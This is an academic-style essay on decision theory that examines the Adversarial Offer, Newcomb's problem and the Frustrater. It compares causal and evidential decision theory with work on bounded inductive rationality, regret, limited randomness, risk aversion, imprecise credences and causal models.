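Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, used this kind of argument to show that some choices are unpredictable in principle. He imagines someone who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option he gets. This person knows everything the predictor knows and has time to draw the same conclusions. If the predictor's information implied that he would choose a certain option, he would work this out and choose another. Scriven concludes that the information implies either a false prediction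 or none at all. He adds that it would be simple to program a computer to behave like this. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer also has a motive to prove the predictor wrong, since he makes money only if the seller is wrong about him.

The seller can't avoid this by working out how the buyer will respond to her prediction and then revising it, because he copies her whole calculation, including any revisions, and acts against her final prediction.

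David Lewis, who later defended two-boxing, and Jane Richardson replied to Scriven in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They accept that both sides could have perfect information and calculate without mistakes, but reject Scriven's unstated premise that both sides could also have enough time to finish. The more the buyer calculates, the more the seller has to calculate to predict him, and the same is true in reverse.

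If the seller and the buyer are both programs, they can't each run the other to the end and then act on the result. Running another program step by step takes at least as many steps as the program itself, so a program that does this and then does anything further takes more steps than the one it ran. Two programs can't each take more steps than the other, so if each waits for the other's result, neither finishes.

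Time limits break the deadlock. Suppose the seller can use a million steps and the buyer a thousand. He starts running her program, runs out of time and falls back on a default, which is to buy B1. She runs all thousand steps of his program, including the abandoned attempt to simulate her, and sees that he buys B1. If the limits were the other way round, he would run her program to the end and buy the full box. In terms of the Adversarial Offer, Lewis and Richardson's analysis gives four cases:

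| | Buyer finishes | Buyer runs out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Seller finishes | Impossible | She predicts his choice |
| Seller runs out of time | He learns her guess and buys the full box | Each can only guess |

Any seller could face a buyer she can't predict, but it doesn't follow that some buyer could escape every possible seller, because for any buyer there could be a seller with enough time to predict him. Lewis and Richardson consider a buyer who can always calculate for as long as he needs, but if the seller could do the same, neither would ever stop. They don't accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle. These limits are a problem for anyone who defends CDT by claiming that its true followers out-think the seller, because no buyer with finite resources can be sure of doing so.

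A buyer could still make his choice hard to predict. His program might run two million steps of a calculation that has no known shortcut, then buy B1 if the result is odd and B2 if it is even. A seller limited to a million steps could only guess. But the extra steps work like a coin toss, and orthodox CDT gives the buyer no reason to run them.

### When it costs a million dollars to know the prediction

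Being able to compute the prediction helps in the Adversarial Offer but can hurt in Newcomb's problem. The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has enough computing power to fully simulate the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it understands the agent's decision theory and knows how much computing power the agent has. The agent follows updateless decision theory, which normally recommends taking one box.

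The agent starts by computing the prediction. It is then certain what the opaque box contains, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whatever the prediction was. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent correctly computes that the box is empty, takes both and gets $1,000. An agent with too little computing power to work out the prediction might have taken one box and received $1 million.

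The online post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* works through two versions of Vladimir Slepnev's formal model of the problem. In both, the agent and the predictor search for mathematical proofs about what the agent will do. They use two sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) and the stronger axioms of set theory (ZFC). ZFC can prove that whatever PA proves is true.

In the first version, the predictor searches for proofs in PA, and the agent searches for proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length. The agent can prove that the million is in the box exactly when it takes one box, so it takes one box and gets the million. In the second version, they swap axioms and the length limit applies to the predictor instead. The agent can now follow the predictor's search to the end and prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 if the forecast is one-boxing, or $1,000 if it is two-boxing.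 It takes both boxes either way, and the predictor, which can prove this in advance, leaves the opaque box empty. One commenter on the post notes that the agent in the second version can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that it is right to take both boxes.

The agent would do better to stop calculating early and take one box while the predictor could still foresee that choice. Stopping early is hard to turn into a general rule, because in other problems the agent does better by calculating for longer.

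In the Adversarial Offer, more calculation can't backfire in this way. If the buyer knows that the seller predicted he would buy B1, he buys B2, and if he knows that she predicted B2, he buys B1. If he knows that she predicted he would buy neither, he buys one of them. No prediction stays correct once he knows it, so the seller can profit only if he doesn't know what she predicted. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an agent who knows the prediction takes both boxes whatever it was, so a prediction of two-boxing stays correct even when he knows about it.

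### Can the buyer know that the seller is 75% accurate?

A reader of Oesterheld's online summary of the Adversarial Offer suspected that the setup is contradictory. It assumes that the seller's accuracy is common knowledge, meaning that both parties know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. If that assumption were contradictory, anything would follow from it, including that CDT recommends buying.

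Oesterheld replied that the contradiction needs a further assumption, that the buyer is logically omniscient and knows his own source code. A logically omniscient agent knows every logical and mathematical truth, so such a buyer knows what his program will output. Suppose it outputs B1. Then he knows that B1 is probably empty and that B2 probably holds $3, so he buys B2, which contradicts the supposition. But CDT doesn't assume that he knows his output. It only requires him to choose by whatever credences he has, and the case for buying holds for any credences.

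The reader then came up with a consistent model. The buyer writes down his decision, and an hour later the seller reads it with probability 0.75 and otherwise reads a random false decision. She fills the boxes according to what she has read. Both can know all this without contradiction. In this model, the written decision causes what goes into the boxes, so CDT would recommend declining. The model therefore shows only that the probabilities are consistent.

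A program can't generally find out what it will choose by first running a copy of itself. The copy would begin by running another copy, which would run another, and none of them would ever reach a decision. So the buyer's uncertainty about what he will do is not a flaw in his reasoning.

### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, reduce the difficulty to a choice between two options, which they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option a₀ pays 1/2 for certain. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ in this same problem and 0 if it chooses a₁, so an agent that takes a₁ gets nothing.

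Suppose a deterministic agent is logically omniscient and always chooses the option with the highest value. If it is going to choose a₀, it knows this and therefore knows that a₁ is worth 1, so it prefers a₁. If it is going to choose a₁, it knows that a₁ is worth 0, so it prefers a₀. In both cases it would choose the option it is not going to choose, so no such agent can exist.

EDT values a₁ on the assumption that the agent chooses it, and on that assumption a₁ pays nothing. This avoids the contradiction only if the agent gives a₁ a probability above zero. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a deterministic agent who knows itself well enough gives probability zero to every act it won't take. Conditional probabilities given an event of probability zero are undefined, so EDT can't evaluate those acts.

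Leaving the agent a little doubt about its choice doesn't fully solve this. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, an agent would take the best option only if cosmic rays disrupted its hardware. Taking that option would be evidence that the agent had malfunctioned and needed resetting, so the option could look bad under EDT for a reason unrelated to its merits.

An agent that isn't omniscient can apply CDT without contradiction. Let p be its credence that its program chooses a₀. Then a₁ is worth p to it and a₀ is worth 1/2, so it takes a₁ whenever p is above 1/2. Suppose it faces the offer again and again and sets p equal to the share of earlier rounds in which it chose a₀. Whenever that share rises above 1/2, it switches to a₁ and gets nothing. Whenever the share falls below 1/2, it goes back to a₀. It ends up choosing each about half the time and averages 1/4 a round, half of what it could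 have had by always taking a₀. (This learning rule is an illustration and does not come from the paper.)

Logical omniscience is unrealistic even when nobody is predicting the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. The standard theory gives no guidance beyond calculating the digit and choosing accordingly, but the calculation is probably far beyond any real agent. An agent who can only guess the digit should presumably value it at 1/2 and take the 0.6.

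### How a bounded agent learns to take the sure payment

Oesterheld and colleagues set a standard for how an agent with limited computing power should act over a long series of decisions, but they don't try to say what it should do in a single one. The agent learns from its rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. In each round t, it chooses an option, states an estimate eₜ of the reward and then receives the actual reward rₜ. It never finds out what rewards the other options would have given.

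The agent compares its choices with a set of hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. The set might include every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate within a certain time. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. Over many rounds, the average of eₜ − rₜ must not stay above zero.
- It tests hypotheses that promise more than it expects. If hₜ is above eₜ in infinitely many rounds, the agent must follow the hypothesis's recommendation in infinitely many test rounds, and these tests must justify rejecting it. The hypothesis's record, the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the test rounds, has to fall without limit.

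Neither condition mentions causation, or evidence about a predictor. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer they are still enough to make the agent take the sure payment:

1. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends a₀ and promises 1/2.
2. In any test round the agent takes a₀ and receives exactly 1/2, so the hypothesis's record is always zero, however often the agent tests it.
3. Since the record never falls, the agent can't justify rejecting the hypothesis infinitely often. From some round onwards, its own estimate must be at least 1/2.
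4. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also reach at least 1/2 in the long run.
5. Let f be the share of rounds in which it takes a₀. Since a₁ pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, the average reward is f/2, which can reach 1/2 only if f approaches 1.

The agent still has to keep testing a hypothesis that recommends a₁ and promises 1, but the tests can become very rare. If it tested this hypothesis in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it would make 20 tests in the first million rounds. These tests would reduce its earnings by 10 units in total, while it would earn roughly 500,000 from a₀. Each test would yield 1 less than the hypothesis promised, so the hypothesis's record would keep falling, as the second condition requires.

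Such agents can exist, unlike the omniscient one. Oesterheld and colleagues construct one by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it estimates, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that keeps overestimating the reward runs out of money and stops winning. The agent gives every hypothesis a small allowance so that those that have run out can eventually bid again, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

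The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis. This is Scriven's argument applied to an agent and its own hypotheses.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general result. If in every round the agent can easily identify an option that pays at least a certain amount, its average reward will eventually be at least the average of those amounts. Suppose a seller repeats the original Adversarial Offer and stays 75% accurate. Declining always pays $0, so the agent must eventually break even on average. Buying loses 25 cents on average, so the agent has to decline in almost every round. Oesterheld and colleagues say that these agents generally choose what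 EDT recommends in simple problems of this kind, and learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

The guarantee applies only in the long run, so the agent might still buy the first thousand boxes a seller offers it. It also covers only the average loss, not the total. Since the tests never stop, a seller could keep collecting an occasional dollar forever, though less and less often.

A causal decision theorist can accept these theorems and deny that they count against CDT. The agent learns only from the rewards it actually receives, whereas under CDT a rational agent must consider what rewards the other options would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately leave out such comparisons. They prove that an agent with limited computing power can learn to avoid these losses, but someone who thinks rational choice depends on those comparisons won't accept their standard of rationality.

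### Why the agent can't keep its regret low

Researchers who study learning algorithms often judge an agent by its regret, which is the difference between the reward it received and the reward it would have received by following the best fixed rule in the same rounds. They commonly require average regret to shrink towards zero.

No deterministic agent can meet this requirement in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent that always takes a₀ earns 1/2 a round, but a₁ would have paid 1 in every one of those rounds, so its average regret is 1/2. More generally, if it takes a₀ in a share f of the rounds, it earns f/2 on average. Holding the payoffs fixed, always taking a₀ would have earned 1/2 and always taking a₁ would have earned f:

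| Share of rounds with a₀ | Average reward | Regret compared with always a₀ | Regret compared with always a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Regret is the larger of the last two figures, so it never falls below 0.25. To reach 0.25, the agent would have to take a₁ half the time, which would halve its earnings. The regret calculation counts a missed payment of 1, but the agent could never have received that payment, because a₁ pays 1 only when the agent doesn't take it.

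An agent that can randomise independently of the payoffs can drive its average regret to zero, but that may not be worth doing. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Oesterheld and colleagues construct, p is the probability that the agent chooses the first option. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than that. The agent's average reward and regret are then

Reward: 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4

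Regret: p²/4

The agent's reward and regret both rise with p, the probability that it chooses the first option. If it always chooses that option, it earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4. If it never does, it earns 1/4 and has no regret. Minimising regret here therefore means minimising reward. A two-boxer would say that the agent who always chooses the first option did pass up an extra 1/4, which repeats the old dispute about whether to hold the payoffs fixed.

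### A generator in place of a coin

A deterministic program can imitate coin tosses with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a short random input, called the seed, into a much longer sequence that looks random. A buyer could use such a sequence to pick boxes, but a seller who knows his code and his seed can compute every purchase in advance. If she knows only the code, she could try every possible seed and rule out those that don't match his earlier purchases. She would have about a million seeds to check if the seed is 20 bits long, but about 3.4 × 10³⁸ if it is 128 bits long. The generator therefore protects him only from sellers who can neither search through that many seeds nor find a shortcut.

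Oesterheld and colleagues think that artificial agents can nearly always randomise well enough in practice. An adversary with an agent's source code would also need the exact state of the machine and all of its inputs to predict the agent. They still don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on the agent's ability to randomise.

*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) is about how much randomness a player needs. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the choices match, and loses 1 if they differ. Neither player can gain an edge over an opponent who chooses at random with equal probability, and doing that for n rounds takes n random bits.

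Budinich and Fortnow prove that if a player has fewer than n(1 − γ) random bits for n rounds, where γ is between 0 and 1, an opponent with unlimited computing power can win an average of at least γ a round. A player with 60 random bits for 100 rounds would lose at least 40 units on average. The opponent lists every sequence of moves that the player's program could produce, one for each possible set of random bits. In each round she predicts the move that most of the remaining sequences have for that round, then crosses out the sequences that don't match the player's actual move.

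Let m be the share of the remaining sequences that agree with her prediction. Her expected winnings in the round are m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1. On average, the player's move also reveals at least 2(1 − m) bits about which sequence he is using. The two add up to at least 1 in each round, and so to at least n over n rounds. He has at most n(1 − γ) bits to reveal, so her expected winnings over the n rounds are at least nγ.

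*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) extends the result to players whose choices are random but biased. The opponent's guaranteed winnings then depend on the entropy of the player's strategy, which measures its randomness in fair coin tosses. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits a toss, so the theorem guarantees the opponent at least 0.53 a round, but she can win 0.8 by predicting heads every time.

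In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who always takes one of the boxes loses $1 when the seller predicts his choice correctly and gains $2 when she doesn't. This is the same as playing matching pennies for $1.50 a round with a 50-cent bonus each round. In a series of 100 offers, a buyer with fewer than 50 random bits would lose an average of at least 0.5 × $1.50 − $0.50 = $0.25 a round to a seller who had unlimited computing power and knew his program. With a $3 prize, her method guarantees her a profit whenever he has fewer than about 67 random bits. If she cut the prize to just above $2, she could profit from a smaller shortage of random bits.

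The seller's method is impractically slow, however, because for a buyer with 60 random bits she would have to list about 10¹⁸ sequences. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also study players whose computing time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds n, such as n² or n³. Whether a few random bits are enough for these players depends on whether one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on them, but no one has proved that they exist.

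If one-way functions exist, a player can stretch a small number of random bits into a sequence that no such opponent can predict noticeably better than by guessing. The number of bits can grow as slowly as any small power of n, the length of the game. If it grows as the square root of n, a game 100 times as long needs only ten times as many bits. If one-way functions don't exist, no efficient generator is safe, and an opponent could efficiently predict the player's moves with an accuracy above 1/2, which would be enough for a seller who could adjust the prize.

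A player can also need fewer random bits if he computes for longer. Budinich and Fortnow show, under a further assumption about how hard some problems are to compute, that a number of random bits proportional to the logarithm of n can be enough. The player needs more computing time than his opponent, whose time must stay below a fixed limit. So a generator that protects a buyer from one seller may fail against another with a faster computer.

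### Contests the buyer can't leave

A player in matching pennies has to choose heads or tails, so if his opponent can predict him perfectly, he loses 1 every round whichever decision theory he follows. An evidential decision theorist expects to lose 1 with either choice, while a causal decision theorist always thinks that one of the choices will at least break even. They would also lose equally in an Adversarial Offer in which the buyer had to take one of the boxes. If the seller's predictions were 75% accurate, both would lose 25 cents on average, and they could avoid the loss only by becoming harder to predict.

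The learning agents of Oesterheld and colleagues aren't safe in such a contest either. The theorem about these agents guarantees them only what some option is sure to pay, which here is a loss of $1. In the actual offer, declining is sure to pay $0, so the theorem protects them from a loss. The buyer can decline without matching the seller's computing power. He only has to act on the fact that she is probably right about any purchase he makes, but CDT tells him to ignore that fact.

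Charging the buyer to decline separates the two causes of his loss. Suppose the seller offers the boxes on the usual terms, but the buyer must pay 10 cents if he buys neither. Under EDT he pays the 10 cents, because he would lose 25 cents on average by buying. Under CDT he buys, because he expects one of the boxes to be worth at least 50 cents more than its price. Of the 25 cents he then loses on average, he loses 10 because the seller can predict him and 15 because he buys instead of declining. If the fee were 30 cents, he would buy under both theories, and the whole 25-cent loss would be due to the seller's ability to predict him.

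## Can causal decision theory be revised so that the buyer declines?

Someone who thinks the buyer should decline can still endorse two-boxing. The buyer's reason to buy comes from CDT's expected-value formula, not from causal dominance, so a causal decision theorist could look for a different formula that still respects dominance. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", but they think a substantially modified theory might avoid the loss. Insisting on ratifiable options doesn't help a buyer who can't randomise, and under policy-CDT he still buys when he has only one choice to make. Other revisions change how he deliberates, how he weighs risk, what form his credences take, or what he counts as an effect of his choice.

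### Deliberating until the credences settle

Under orthodox CDT, the buyer can calculate once, using the credences he starts with. Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce developed a stricter version, deliberational CDT, on which he must first use all the free information he has, including what his own leanings suggest about the seller's prediction. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes the procedure:

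1. Calculate the expected value of every option from your current credences.
2. Become more confident that you will choose the option that now looks best.
3. Adjust your credences about the world to fit.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

In Newcomb's problem, at every round of deliberation, taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, so the agent becomes increasingly confident that she will take both and settles on doing so.

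In the Adversarial Offer, suppose the seller is 75% accurate and her errors fall equally on the two options the buyer doesn't take. If b is his credence that he will buy B1, then his credence that she predicted B1 is 0.75b + 0.125(1 − b), and

U(B1) = (0.875 − 0.625b) × $3 − $1 = $1.625 − $1.875b

A buyer who starts 80% confident of declining and 10% confident of buying each box values each box at about $1.44 more than its price, so he becomes less confident of declining. There is always at least one box that he is at most 50% confident of buying, and he expects that box to be worth at least 69 cents more than its price. His confidence that he will decline therefore falls to zero, and he settles at 50% for each box. Solomon finds the same pattern in the Frustrater, where deliberation alone rules out the safe envelope.

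So deliberation rules out declining, the one option that would have saved the buyer's money. He ends up indifferent between the boxes. If he then simply picks one, and the seller predicts his pick with 75% accuracy, he loses 25 cents on average.

On Schwarz's version of CDT, an agent can rationally choose an option only if it has the highest expected value at the moment of choice. None of the buyer's three options passes this test, since settling on any of them would be evidence that another is better. He should therefore stay undecided until something other than a decision settles what he does. In discussing Gallow's three boxes, Schwarz calls plans like this "weakly acceptable", meaning that an agent can't rationally choose them but can rationally end up carrying them out. Applied to the Adversarial Offer, this means that the buyer can rationally end up with a box, although he can't rationally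 choose one.

Whether he profits depends on whether the seller can foresee how his indecision will end. If she can't, he gains 50 cents on average and has no reason to pay the 20-cent fee on Monday. As Schwarz points out, he then does better than a follower of EDT, who gains nothing. But such a seller no longer predicts his purchases with 75% accuracy, so he avoids the loss because he faces a different offer from the one Oesterheld and Conitzer describe.

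If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, staying undecided is worth −25 cents, because the box he ends up with is probably empty. Declining is worth $0, and at equal credences each box still looks worth 69 cents more than its price, so every definite choice looks better than indecision. But none of those choices is stable either. Schwarz suggests one might say that declining is still intuitively better than buying, or that the norms of rationality "fall silent", so that no option is either permissible or forbidden.

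The theory can rank declining above buying only if it has a rule for comparing unstable options. An obvious rule gives each option the value it would have if the buyer were sure of choosing it. Declining is then worth $0 and each box −$0.25, so he declines. But EDT assigns the same values. The combined theory would follow CDT when some option is stable, as two-boxing is in Newcomb's problem, and EDT when none is. This is consistent, but its defender has to explain why news value should decide the choice here but have no weight in Newcomb's problem.

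If the norms do not apply, CDT no longer recommends a losing purchase, but it does not forbid one either. A buyer would break no rule by accepting the offer every day and losing an average of 25 cents each time, or by paying 20 cents beforehand to protect himself from the loss.

### Risk aversion and the Frustrater

Declining is also the only option that carries no risk. Perhaps people who think the buyer should decline are just averse to risk, in which case the offer raises an old question about gambling and not a new one about prediction. Solomon makes this argument about the Frustrater, Spencer and Wells's choice between two boxes and an envelope:

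| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

By CDT's formula at least one box is always worth $50 or more, so CDT never recommends the envelope.

Many people find this advice plainly wrong, but Spencer knows that defenders of CDT distrust such intuitions, so he also gives an argument. It uses his choice between a room where the agent gets $35 and a room where she faces the Frustrater, and it has two premises:

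- If CDT is true, an agent who knows she always follows it strictly prefers the Frustrater's room.
- An agent who knows she always follows CDT strictly prefers the $35 room.

The first premise follows from the Guaranteed Principle. If CDT is true, its followers are rational, and a rational agent prefers a room where she can be sure of $40 to a room where she can only get $35. The second is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose her credences are 0.4 that the Frustrater predicted A, 0.4 that it predicted B and 0.2 that it predicted the envelope. Suppose too that when one box holds all the money, she has only a 20% chance of taking that box. Entering the Frustrater's room is then worth

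0.4 × 0.2 × $100 + 0.4 × 0.2 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $26

This is less than $35. Since she can't strictly prefer each room to the other, CDT must be false. Spencer considers one way to avoid this conclusion. If she could choose the whole sequence "enter the Frustrater's room and take a box" at the door, CDT would value the best such sequence at $50 or more, and she would no longer prefer the $35. But he denies that such options exist, because at the door she can choose only a room.

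Both the intuition and the argument lose their force if a causal decision theorist can take the envelope. To show that she can, Solomon uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

Value = worst outcome + Σ (improvement over the next-worst outcome) × r(probability of at least that much)

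If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to good outcomes that she may not get. The theory can account for a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described. Many people prefer 1 unit of value for certain to a lottery with a 10% chance of 2 units, an 89% chance of 1 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of 2 units to an 11% chance of 1. Ordinary expected value can't produce both preferences, but r(p) = p² can. The first lottery is then worth 0.9901, less than the certain 1, and the 10% chance of 2 units is worth 0.02, more than the 0.0121 for the 11% chance of 1.

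Now suppose an agent with the same attitude to risk faces the Frustrater, and her credence is 0.5 that it predicted the envelope and 0.25 that it predicted each box. Each box is then worth

0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25

She takes the envelope. If she expects to take it, she also chooses the room where she can take it. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because the extra $1,000 raises the worst outcome and leaves the possible improvement unchanged.

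Solomon leaves open whether it is rational to be averse to risk about value itself, rather than money. A causal decision theorist who thinks it irrational can dismiss the preference for the envelope as the same mistake that Allais's subjects made. Solomon admits that this does not so easily explain away the intuition about the two rooms. He also notes that risk aversion makes no difference in Ahmed's version of Death in Damascus with a free coin, where every option is equally risky. He counts this in his favour, because an explanation that fitted every alleged counterexample would look suspicious.

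### Can a seller exploit a risk-averse buyer?

Solomon doesn't discuss the Adversarial Offer, so the calculations here are an application of his method and not his own. If q is the buyer's credence that a box is full and X is the prize, the box is worth

−$1 + r(q) × X

With r(p) = p², a buyer who thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3 values it at −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25, so he declines. The seller would have to offer more than $4 to tempt him. If she is 75% accurate, she pays out on a quarter of her sales and would lose money with such a prize, so she can't exploit him. A seller who is 90% accurate still can, for example with a prize of $6:

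Buyer's value: −$1 + 0.25 × $6 = $0.50

Seller's average profit: $1 − 0.10 × $6 = $0.40

A buyer at even credences accepts any prize above $1/r(1/2), and a seller with accuracy a makes money on any prize below $1/(1 − a). She can therefore exploit him whenever a is above 1 − r(1/2):

| Risk weight r(p) | Prize that tempts the buyer | Accuracy the seller needs |
|---|---|---|
| p (risk-neutral) | Above $2 | Above 50% |
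| p² | Above $4 | Above 75% |
| p³ | Above $8 | Above 87.5% |

Risk aversion makes the buyer harder to exploit, but only a buyer who cares about nothing except the worst outcome is safe from every fallible seller. He would also turn down a bet with a 99.9% chance of winning a fortune and a 0.1% chance of losing a cent.

With r(p) = p² and a $3 prize, the buyer declines the 75% accurate seller's offer only if his credences stay close to even, because he buys as soon as he thinks a box is more than about 58% likely to be full. The buyer in the earlier example, who gave B2 a 60% chance, would value it at 8 cents more than its price and buy it. Declining is also unstable. Once the buyer is confident that he will decline, he should think each box is 87.5% likely to be full, and even with his aversion to risk, he would then value each at about $1.30 more than its price.

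Solomon acknowledges that the Frustrater has the same feature, since an agent who is sure enough that it predicted the envelope prefers a box. He replies that causal decision theorists shouldn't expect the envelope to be best for every set of credences. The only reason to expect this is that people who take a box usually find it empty, and causal decision theorists already disregard that sort of evidence in Newcomb's problem.

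He also combines risk aversion with deliberation. Against a Frustrater that is 90% accurate, an agent with r(p) = p² settles at a credence of about 0.85 that she will take the envelope and 0.07 for each box. If these credences are read as the probabilities with which she acts, she usually takes the envelope. In the Adversarial Offer, however, with a 75% accurate seller, a $3 prize and errors that fall equally on the other options, the same method gives a credence of about 0.05 for declining and 0.48 for each box. A buyer who acted with those probabilities would accept 95% of the time and lose about 24 cents per offer. If the seller's only errors about people who buy were to mix up the two boxes, the buyer would decline more often, but still only about 21% of the time.

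Spencer's argument about the two rooms also applies again once the agent deliberates. If she expects to take the envelope only 85% of the time, she has about a 13% chance of leaving the Frustrater's room with nothing. With r(p) = p², the room is worth about 0.87² × $40, or $30, to her, so she prefers the certain $35. She can't avoid this by being sure in advance that she will take the envelope. If she is sure, she should be 90% confident that the Frustrater predicted it, and each box is then worth $45.25 to her, which is more than the envelope. With this attitude to risk, taking the envelope is stable only if the Frustrater is less than about 77% accurate, so Solomon's reply doesn't work for the original case, in which the Frustrater is reliable.

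### Judging each option by its worst credence

The buyer always calculates that some box is worth buying because he assigns a single probability to each of the seller's possible predictions. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that this may be unrealistic. The buyer could instead have imprecise credences, meaning that he considers several probability distributions without settling on one. He then judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it.

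Suppose he considers two distributions. On one of them, B1 has a 25% chance of being full and B2 a 75% chance, and on the other these figures are reversed:

| | B1 probably empty | B2 probably empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | +$1.25 | −$0.25 |
| Buy B2 | +$1.25 | −$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Toss an unpredictable coin | +$0.50 | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |

Without a coin, the buyer declines, and because he expects to decline, he doesn't pay the 20-cent fee on Monday either. If he has a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict, he strictly prefers to toss it and would pay up to 50 cents to do so. This is a second advantage over orthodox CDT, which never gives him a reason to prefer the coin.

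He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If his credences that the million is there range from 1% to 99%, the lowest expected payoff is $10,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. More generally, if one option causally dominates another, meaning it is better in every state the choice can't affect, then it is better on every distribution over those states, so its worst case is also better.

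This protection depends on which distributions he considers. If he thought each box was between 40% and 60% likely to be full, his lowest expected gain from buying a box would be 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20, and he would buy. To be safe from a seller who can adjust the prize, his lowest credence that each box is full must be no higher than her error rate. He can ensure this by including the credences he would have after buying B1 and after buying B2. He also has to keep considering these distributions while he leans towards declining. If he updated on that leaning, both boxes would be likely to be full on every distribution, and he would buy.

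The main drawback appears when no one is predicting the buyer. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and he may buy one of two $1 tickets. One pays $3 if the next ball is red, and the other pays $3 if it is black. If his credence in red ranges from 25% to 75%, he refuses both, although on every distribution he considers, at least one ticket is worth at least 50 cents more than its price.

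Some philosophers hold that a rational agent offered two complementary bets always accepts at least one, and anyone who maximises expected value with a single probability distribution will do so. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the buyer loses money by doing this in their offer, where B1 and B2 are roughly complementary. They cite Seamus Bradley, who argues that agents with imprecise credences should reject the principle and can thereby avoid certain other Dutch books.

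Another drawback is that the rule can make the buyer decline a friendly seller's offer, even when buying would be profitable. Suppose a seller with 75% accuracy puts $3 in the box she predicts the buyer will buy and leaves the other empty. Buying a box from her gains 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25 on average. But if the buyer's set of distributions includes the credences he would have after buying each box, then B1 is probably empty on one distribution and B2 is probably empty on another, so he declines. He also declines the hostile seller's offer without taking her hostility into account. Still, if he considers a wide enough range of distributions, he declines the hostile seller's offer however accurate she is, and he continues to two-box in Newcomb's problem.

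### What does the buyer control?

A causal decision theorist could also keep the formula and change the account of causation. Many recent writers represent decisions with causal models, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside and deleting the arrows that lead into it. In MacDermott and colleagues' model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision rule influences both the choice and the prediction. Applying CDT means intervening on the choice, which deletes the arrow from the rule to the choice. The choice then carries no information about the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes.

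Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem shows how much depends on where one intervenes. He supposes that the theory an agent follows can influence the prediction, for instance through the agent's eye movements or neural activity. If agents with accurate beliefs follow CDT, they intervene on the act and take both boxes. But a policy-maker who could decide which theory a whole population follows would intervene on the theory. Let Δ be the amount by which switching people from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. CDT then makes people richer on average only if

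Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001

Within a single causal model, intervening on the act favours two-boxing, but intervening on the theory favours one-boxing unless the theory has almost no effect on the prediction.

*Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* (2022) argues that CDT's advice depends on what causation means. It distinguishes temporal CDT, which treats causes as physical processes ordered in time, from structural CDT, which defines causation in terms of constraints on the sources of variation in a system. The paper describes a scheme that tricks followers of temporal CDT into poor choices in a bandit problem, where an agent has to learn which of several options gives the highest reward. It reports that structural CDT avoids this trap. It also proposes an axiom for deciding which way the causal arrows point in a decision problem and stresses the role of the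 agent's perspective.

Whether the buyer declines depends on whether an arrow may run from today's purchase to yesterday's prediction. If it may, buying B1 makes B1 likely to be empty in the sense relevant to the formula, so the purchase is worth −25 cents and he declines. But in Newcomb's problem, the corresponding arrow would make him take one box.

Causal models alone don't settle which arrows to draw. In 1994, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed formulating CDT in terms of interventions. Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* raises three problems for their proposal and suggests that fixing them leads back to roughly the theories that Lewis and Skyrms already had. On Lewis's theory, the buyer still buys.

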